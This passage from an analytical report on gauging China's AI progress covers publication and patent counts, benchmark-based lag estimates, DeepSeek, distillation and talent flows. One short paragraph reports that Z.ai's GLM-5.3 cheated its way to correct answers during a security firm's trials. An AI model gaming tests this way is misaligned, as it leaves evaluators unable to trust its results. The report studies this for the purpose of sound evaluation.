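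American developers' secrecy is also a problem. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Stanford HAI warns that it can't fully substantiate recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute because the American developers have not reported theirs. An outside analyst may therefore know more about a Chinese model than about the American model it supposedly trails.

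Stanford's publication figures cover only work in English, so they probably understate China's output. CSET could read Chinese journal articles through a subscription but not the full text of theses, which may have been more relevant, judging by their titles. Chinese databases can also restrict foreign readers' access.

### Patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. China's lead is even larger in patents than in papers. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) puts China's generative-AI patent filings over a decade at six times the American total. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows China's share of granted AI patents rising sharply between 2010 and 2024.

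A filing shows only that someone applied for a patent. A grant means that an examiner accepted the invention as new, but not that anyone uses it. For years many Chinese local governments subsidized patents, so some applicants could profit from filing even if the invention had little value. The AI Index finds that American patents still have a higher impact. China's sixfold lead in filings is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its models, since subsidies could have produced that lead whether or not the models are good.

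Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, which is a long time in AI. Companies also have good reason to keep a training recipe secret rather than patent it, because a competitor could copy a published recipe on its own machines without anyone noticing. Patents are probably more informative about chips and cooling equipment, which change more slowly and which a buyer can take apart.

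### The flood of AI-assisted papers

Paper counts are becoming less useful for another reason. On arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some research tasks faster and easier. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two papers a month while it works out better rules.

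Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, notes that the AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Some of the growth is real research done faster. But Wen (2026), writing for a Chinese technology outlet, reports arXiv's complaint that researchers are slicing one piece of work into several "salami" papers. A laboratory that switches from publishing one solid paper to three thin ones triples its count without doing more research.

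In the earlier invented example, suppose AI tools make papers more likely to look strong to a busy reader, raising the chance from 0.6 to 0.8 for a program close to the frontier and from 0.4 to 0.7 for a weaker one. The likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.14, so a strong-looking paper raises a 30 percent estimate to 33 percent instead of 39. An analyst can recover some of the difference by having an expert read the paper carefully, but this is expensive.

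The cap also makes it harder to tell why a team is posting fewer papers. After October 2026, the team may have moved to secret work, or its usual submitter may have reached the limit, which is more likely because rejected papers count toward the two. Large laboratories have many people who can submit, so a sharp drop across a whole laboratory would still deserve attention.

### Papers and the five parts of a program

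Papers and patents are most informative about skilled people. They record who has worked on what, with whom and where, and the author list of a technical report identifies people who have taken part in a large training run. Counts of these people are unreliable because some names aren't matched to a specific person and some co-authors appear only once. An old paper also doesn't show whether its authors have since left.

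A sound paper establishes a minimum for the laboratory's best internal model, because the laboratory could already do what the paper reports some months ago. It does not establish a maximum, and counts of papers and patents add almost no information about the model.

Papers give a similar minimum for computing capacity, but only when the authors report their hardware, and only for the experiments they chose to describe. Papers are therefore a poor basis for estimating a company's total stock of chips, let alone a country's.

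Papers and patents are weak evidence of how governments and militaries use AI. Researchers' affiliations can reveal military ties. Wang Feiyue, a prolific author in CSET's collection, held posts at both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology. But a paper that proposes an AI system for drones doesn't show that any army has bought it. CSET also set aside many of the military papers it found because the technology was old. Government institutions produced a quarter of China's AI papers in 2024, but that figure presumably includes ordinary state research institutes.

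Papers are good evidence of research directions, especially when national funding codes and official goals match those directions. CSET could reasonably conclude from papers that Chinese scientists were exploring several routes to general AI. It could not learn from them which route the leadership would give the most chips, or when anyone expected to achieve general AI.

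## Released models

A technical report contains only what the developer chose to write down. When the developer also releases the model, outsiders can test it themselves. How much they learn depends on whether they can download the parameters or only send questions to a service the developer runs.

### Open weights and closed services

An analyst who has a model's parameters can count them, see how its layers fit together and work out what hardware it needs. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 are needed just to hold the model. The analyst can also time the model on rented machines to estimate what each answer costs to produce.

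Open weights also make it easier to study a model's behavior, such as which requests it refuses and whether someone can retrain it to stop refusing. But the files don't show how many training runs failed, and outsiders must still rely on the developer's claims about how many tokens and chips it used.

An analyst can observe a closed service's answers, response times and prices. But the operator can change the model without notice, put a filter in front of it, or keep the test questions and train on them later. The price may also be well below the cost of running the service. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that leading Chinese developers were operating at a heavy loss with help from state funds and subsidized computing.

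Outsiders first tested Kimi K3 through a hosted service. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined it before Moonshot was due to release the weights. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the hosting setup limited them to a selection of cybersecurity tests. Their overall cyber score for the model therefore comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a larger margin of error than the scores for other models.

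### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's latest broad assessment of a Chinese model appears to be *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai internationally, had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI assessed a newer version, GLM-5.3, in September, but only for its cyber abilities.

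The evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or adjust the answers. They used a compressed version that stores each parameter in eight bits, because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its customers. They then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results, so they had probably installed the model correctly.

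Small choices in how a model is tested can change its scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. For longer tasks, the model ran in a simple program that let it use tools, with a fixed limit on tokens. CAISI tested American models with their outer safety filters turned off so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities.

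These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (high school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
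| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

OpenAI made GPT-5.5, and Anthropic made the other two American models. All four models score close to 100 percent in mathematics, so those scores barely distinguish them. Differences near the top of a scale are also easy to underrate. GLM-5.2 is only 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but gets nearly twice as many questions wrong.

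PortBench separates them much better. CAISI wrote this benchmark and has not published it, so developers can't easily train on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI then combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

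$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including some older ones, and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on the same kind of scale. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

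The last step was to find an American model of similar ability. GLM-5.2 performed at the same level as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2.

CAISI has a stake in the results. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. But CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model of its time, and outsiders with enough chips can repeat the public tests, though not PortBench, which produced one of the largest gaps.

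### Turning scores into months

The usual way to calculate a lag is to find when the leading models first reached the same score:

$$L = t_{\text{release}} - t_{\text{match}}$$

Here $t_{\text{release}}$ is the release date of the Chinese model and $t_{\text{match}}$ is the release date of the first American model that was about as good. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek published scores that placed the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older.

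The six-month disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI committed to a list before it saw any results. That is a good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate, though the choice of tests still affects it. V4 Pro scored 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. CAISI did not include that test in its GLM-5.2 assessment two months later. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have similar scores on the eight benchmarks that both assessments list, so the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six may be partly due to the missing test.

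Another method is to divide the gap in points by the speed at which the leaders improve:

$$L = \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per month}}$$

Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind closed ones on its combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points equals about seven months of progress, yet Epoch AI puts the average lag at only four months.

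Both numbers can be right, because the frontier moves in jumps and may recently have risen faster than its long-run trend. If the leaders gain 8 points in four months, a rival 8 points behind is four months behind. A lag in months can therefore shrink when the leaders speed up, even if the rival gets no closer in ability.

A country's lag is smallest on the day it releases a new model and grows until its next release. Most journalists make their comparisons just after a Chinese release, which tends to give the lowest figures for China's lag.

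### The latest estimates

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months in 2026, regardless of country. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind.

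*Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag of Chinese models at three to 12 months, according to Huxiu's Chinese edition (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months.

Other estimates are percentages. Stanford HAI put the gap at 2.7 percent in its 2026 index, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower six months earlier.

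Such percentages depend on the scale. On Epoch AI's index, where recent models score about 150, an 8-point gap is about 5 percent and can correspond to either four or seven months. The same gap would be a much larger percentage if the scale started at 130. Percentages from different rankings are therefore not comparable. A drop from 9 to 6 percent in one month probably reflects a single new model.

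The gap is smaller in the newest rankings than in the averages. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, ranked fourth on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3 points behind the best American model, according to the Korean article *Chinese AI in close pursuit of the US* (Park, 2026).

Estimates for a single skill can differ as much as overall ones. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Z.ai's model with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the finding that a rival has nearly caught up does not favor their employer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind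 on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and found a somewhat longer lag for the same model. A model can have the leader's most alarming skill and still perform worse across a broad set of cyber tasks.

As of late 2026, released Chinese models appear to trail released American ones by about four to eight months on broad tests. The larger estimates deserve more weight for judging how well a model handles unfamiliar work, because CAISI's unpublished tests produced some of the widest gaps.

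### DeepSeek in December 2024 and January 2025

The best-known misjudgment of a Chinese program concerned DeepSeek, a company that had published a great deal. Specialists already knew of it, although according to a photo caption in Gul (2026), *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money.

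In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used to train its reasoning model. In May it released DeepSeek-V2, which needed much less memory to run than comparable models, and charged so little for it that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. A paper in August described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In November, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of an interview with Liang, and DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online for anyone to try.

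DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, both with open weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. It scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Observers had not expected a little-known company to do this with chips that US export controls had restricted, or to give the result away. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors seemed to fear that cheap training would reduce demand for chips.

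The fear centered on a cost of about $6 million, which many reports attached to R1. The figure came from the V3 report, and DeepSeek had calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

$$2.788 \times 10^{6} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covered the main training run and the shorter stages after it. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported a separate cost of $294,000 for the further training that turned V3 into R1.

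The cost of DeepSeek's V3 should therefore be compared with that of an American model's final training run, not with an American company's budget. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought V3 was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost roughly fitted the existing trend of falling costs. Amodei was arguing for export controls at the time, so he had a reason to play down the achievement. Even so, his comparison was more informative than setting $6 million against the billions American companies were spending on data centers.

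A second dispute was over how many chips DeepSeek had, and which kinds. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train V3. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States had barred from China since 2022. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 for China, where companies could legally buy them for some of the period. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

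None of this contradicts the V3 report, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. The two larger estimates agree on the total, but Wang's account would mean that DeepSeek had evaded export controls on a huge scale, while SemiAnalysis's would mean that it could have bought many of the chips legally. The estimates were also not clearly independent, since the head of SemiAnalysis had already mentioned 50,000 chips in public in November. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, and Nvidia replied that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Analysts' methods for counting chips have not publicly settled the matter.

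The failure was mainly one of attention. The papers were in English, the models were free to download, and the V3 report had been online for a month when the market fell. Anyone who had followed DeepSeek since May had good reason to expect a strong reasoning model, though probably not its exact release date. Investors then made an error of analysis by misreading a number that DeepSeek had explained quite clearly. Collection fell short only on the chips, where public evidence was limited.

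DeepSeek's impact was harder to predict than it seems in hindsight. Many Chinese companies were releasing models in 2024, and most did not cause a panic a few months later. But few had 10,000 advanced chips and had also started a price war, so a list of ten companies worth watching should have included DeepSeek. It is not publicly known whether US intelligence agencies had secretly warned about DeepSeek. People still cited the episode as a reason to reorganize the agencies' open-source intelligence work.

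### High scores that overstate ability

A developer can raise a model's benchmark scores by training it on questions that resemble the benchmark's, or on leaked copies of the questions themselves. Analysts can check for this by comparing the model's results on public and private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on the private PortBench.

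CAISI's results for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, suggest that DeepSeek did not tune its model to the public test. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on the private PortBench, almost the same as DeepSeek's 74 and 44. The gap may instead arise because PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The private test is still the better guide to ability, but a gap between the two scores does not prove that a developer cheated.

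Models can also cheat during a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on trials of Z.ai's model by the security company Irregular. An evaluator who looks only at final answers would count correct answers reached by cheating as successes, so someone has to read the record of how the model reached them.

Kimi K3 is a strong model with uneven results. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But it did badly in the exploit-building tests by UK AISI and CAISI. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

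### Distillation

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. That is plausible because American models with safeguards often refuse to help with attacks, which leaves fewer examples to copy. Moonshot may also have put less effort into training the model for these tasks, and a test score isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House Homeland Security Committee said federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. The committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended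 on distillation.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials had already answered the complaint in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

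The investigation itself relied on open sources. The reporters went through more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for a model in Alibaba's Qwen series. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored that material before training smaller Qwen models.

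These papers are strong evidence that Chinese researchers distill American models, since the researchers described it themselves, but weaker evidence that China's best models depend on it. The examples involve further training existing models or training small ones, and distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. The government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to use American models.

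People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the narrower gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

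The coming year may provide a partial test. If American companies block most distillation and Chinese models then fall further behind, the US official's view will look stronger. But the causes will be hard to separate, because Washington announced tighter chip controls in November 2026, and a chip shortage could produce the same result.

An army that runs a distilled model can use all of the model's capabilities, so whether the model was distilled hardly affects an estimate of the immediate threat. It matters much more for a forecast of what the laboratory could build on its own.

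### Models that laboratories keep back

A released model, like a paper, shows only the minimum capability of a laboratory's best internal model. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but supplied it only to selected organizations that would use it to secure software. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. A foreign analyst who had tested only Opus 4.8 would have badly underestimated what Anthropic could build.

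Anthropic publicly disclosed that Mythos Preview existed. But a company that wanted to hide such a model could say nothing, and tests of its released models would give the same results either way.

Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, if only because training and testing take time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after K3, and for part of that time Moonshot must have had a better model than its best public one. Such delays add weeks or a few months of uncertainty to any estimate of the lag, and they affect the American side too.

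It is less clear whether Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed for good. Some have long done so. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service, and ByteDance has done the same with its main Doubao models. But most of the Chinese models that impressed outsiders in 2026 were open-weight, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it promised to post the weights on 4 November.

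Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August as an open-weight model but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By late September anyone could download it. New licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The House committees also noted reports that Beijing had considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. So far these changes look more like delay and bargaining than a general retreat from open weights, though a decision in Beijing could change that quickly.

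## Hiring and career records

A company that stops releasing its models still has to hire people, and those people usually have a public record of degrees, papers and past employers. Analysts can reconstruct the careers of known staff and count researchers who move between countries to learn about the people a program already has or could recruit. They can also read job advertisements, which describe the people a program wants and so can offer clues about its future.

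### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The fullest public study of one laboratory's staff is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), from Stanford University's Hoover Institution and Institute for Human-Centered AI. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research that builds a profile of each author. They traced 211 people and found employers or universities for 201.

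Of those 201, 111 (55 percent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China could now train frontier researchers largely on its own.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had affiliations only in China.

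The missing authors matter more than the small drop. The first study had no affiliations for 22 authors, and the update had none for 85. The China-only share would be 50 percent in the first study and 41 percent in the update if every missing author had spent time abroad, and 60 and 65 percent if none had. The true figures are probably in the upper part of those ranges, because the missing authors in the first study seem to be mostly junior and have had less time to go abroad. A large share of DeepSeek's authors never left China, but these figures are too incomplete to tell whether that share is rising or falling.

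### Shared names and incomplete author lists

Some of the profiles are probably wrong. The American institutions in the first study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center in Texas, and Zero to Three, a charity for babies and toddlers. OpenAlex probably merged the records of different people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet, a problem CSET's researchers also had, although an AI researcher could have worked at any of these places. The study even shows DeepSeek's founder, the Hangzhou investor Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States.

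The sample allows a rough estimate of how common such errors are. Everyone in it had recently worked on a DeepSeek paper, so nearly all should have been in China. OpenAlex placed 30 of the 201 elsewhere in 2025. Two of those recorded as having settled in the United States were among the 31 people who had worked on all five papers. Some of the 30 may have been interns, outside collaborators or people who had just left. But Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counted only 25 departures among 391 DeepSeek authors, or 6.4 percent, so the 15 percent that OpenAlex placed abroad looks too high.

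The Economist reported in March 2026 that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. Zegart and Johnston listed foreign affiliations for at least four of the 18 core contributors, including one at a British branch of a drug-research company. The two accounts could both be true, since a visiting student can have an affiliation without earning a degree. The drug-company affiliation seems more likely to belong to a different person with the same name.

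Wrongly listing a foreign employer removes someone from the China-only group, so these errors lower the study's main finding. Other errors could raise it, because OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications and would miss a master's degree abroad if the student published nothing.

Merged profiles are a bigger problem for the study's claim that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than journalists had suggested. The evidence was their citation counts, which had a median of 249, and a merged profile credits a researcher with someone else's citations. By the time of the update, the median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own recent papers. Those citations reflect the company's success and don't measure how experienced its staff were when they joined.

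The author lists are also imperfect measures of research staff. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in data annotation, business, compliance and design without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. The V3 report listed all such staff as authors. Of its 197 names, only 148 were purely in research and engineering, so anyone who treats the full list as a count of AI researchers will overstate the number by about a third. Another company might credit only its senior scientists, which would make it look much smaller than DeepSeek even if the two had equal staffs.

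### Returning to China and staying in America

The Hoover update also reports that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as evidence that American institutions train researchers who leave. But the sample includes only people who worked for a Chinese company, so it excludes, for example, a Chinese student who earned a doctorate in California and joined Google. The result would look much the same whether the United States was keeping 10 percent of its Chinese researchers or 90 percent.

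Measuring retention requires starting with people in America and following them forward. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They began with 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere.

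That may surprise people who follow the news, because reporters write about famous people who go home. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* mentions Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them return to China, three times the rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found. The student may know younger people, who could well be more likely to leave.

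The famous cases still deserve attention, because a simple count gives Yang the same weight as a researcher who had no effect on anyone's program. Of the ten who went to China, Yang and one other founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities.

### Where leading researchers study and work

The newest figures on talent flows also use NeurIPS. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, examined about 40 percent of the authors at the 2025 conference. The Economist had earlier sampled 600 papers at random from the same conference. Both define a leading researcher as someone with a paper accepted there and use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin.

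| NeurIPS 2025 authors | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | more than 10,000 | almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 13% | 12% |
| Work in China | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the US | 34% | 32% |
| Those with a first degree in China who work there | 69% | 68% |

In 2022, by Carnegie's figures, 46 percent worked in the United States and 27 percent in China. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 and 28 percent for the same year, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a change. The reversal since then is too large to be explained by discrepancies between sources.

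The two 2025 samples agree closely, which suggests that neither was badly drawn. But both consist of NeurIPS authors, so their agreement can't show that these authors are typical of the people who build frontier models. The Economist gives good reasons to doubt it: Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. "Leading" is also a generous word for this group, since the conference accepted roughly a quarter of the papers submitted, and the accepted papers had 25,677 authors.

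Conference authors may differ greatly from a laboratory's staff. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, while The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from there. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff, but an analyst who used NeurIPS to estimate the makeup of OpenAI would have greatly overestimated the share with Chinese degrees.

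Other definitions of AI talent change which country leads and by how much. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, although the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017.

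Carnegie also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures closely match the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so many of those people could have moved ten or twenty years ago rather than in 2025.

### DeepSeek's advertisements in Ulanqab

In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised several senior posts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cold weather and plenty of electricity. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reports that the staff would manage a data center from initiation through construction to operation, for up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. In *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, Xu (2026), who follows the company closely, describes assuming that its data centers were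 mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing until a Bloomberg report and DeepSeek's own advertisement pointed to Inner Mongolia.

The advertisements were informative because they specified both place and duties. A company that rents computing might want a technician near the machines, but it has little use for someone to oversee construction. Suppose an analyst had put the chance that DeepSeek was building its own site at 20 percent (the numbers here are again invented). If a company that is building would post such an advertisement with probability 0.6, and one that isn't with probability 0.03, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the estimate rises to 83 percent, a larger change than most papers or benchmark scores would justify.

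More evidence followed in August. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* reported a notice on DeepSeek's website seeking electrical, heating, civil and other engineers for large-scale data center construction, with posts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. TechNode noted that the listings mentioned liquid cooling and sites ranging from megawatt rooms to gigawatt campuses. Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in an online directory, now lists a planned one-gigawatt site that could partly open by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The entry is weak confirmation because it cites only unnamed sources, who may have read the same advertisements.

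The advertisements revealed much less about size. A gigawatt is a thousand times a megawatt, and the range may describe the experience DeepSeek wanted in applicants rather than what it planned to build. Liquid cooling suggests densely packed chips that use a lot of power, but the listings also mentioned air cooling. An outsider could not tell from the listings which chips DeepSeek would install, or whether it could get enough of them.

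Comparing many companies' job advertisements helps show whether one company's plans are unusual. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that MiniMax, another Chinese startup, was seeking people to help build its own data centers. Moonshot was advertising for staff to procure data centers as well as cloud computing. DeepSeek's plan thus looks like part of a wider move among Chinese startups, one that Alibaba and ByteDance had made years earlier.

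An advertisement is still only a statement of intent. Companies may leave old ones up to collect applications, copy the wording from competitors, or cancel a project before anyone starts work. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company filled a post. When DeepSeek advertised in Ulanqab again in August, the project may have been growing, or the company may have failed to find people in April. A lack of advertisements is even harder to interpret, because a company can recruit through its staff's friends and former classmates. An analyst should look for later evidence, such as an employee with the advertised title or a building on the advertised site.

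### Why talent data changes slowly

Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Someone counting Tsinghua's computer science graduates in 2015 could reasonably have expected strong Chinese AI companies one day, but could not have predicted that model or its release date.

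National figures change slowly because careers do. Most researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 had chosen their universities years earlier, and Carnegie published its analysis nine months after the conference. By then, several generations of models had been replaced. The figures are a better guide to how many laboratories a country could staff over the next decade than to what any of them can do now. The same researchers will also produce very different models with 2,000 chips than with 50,000.

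A single team can lose people much faster than the company as a whole. Tech Buzz China found that only two of the 15 most frequent authors on DeepSeek's earlier model papers had left, but a key contributor to R1 left for ByteDance. If most of R1's 18 core contributors had also left, DeepSeek's overall attrition rate would still have looked modest.

### Profiling named people

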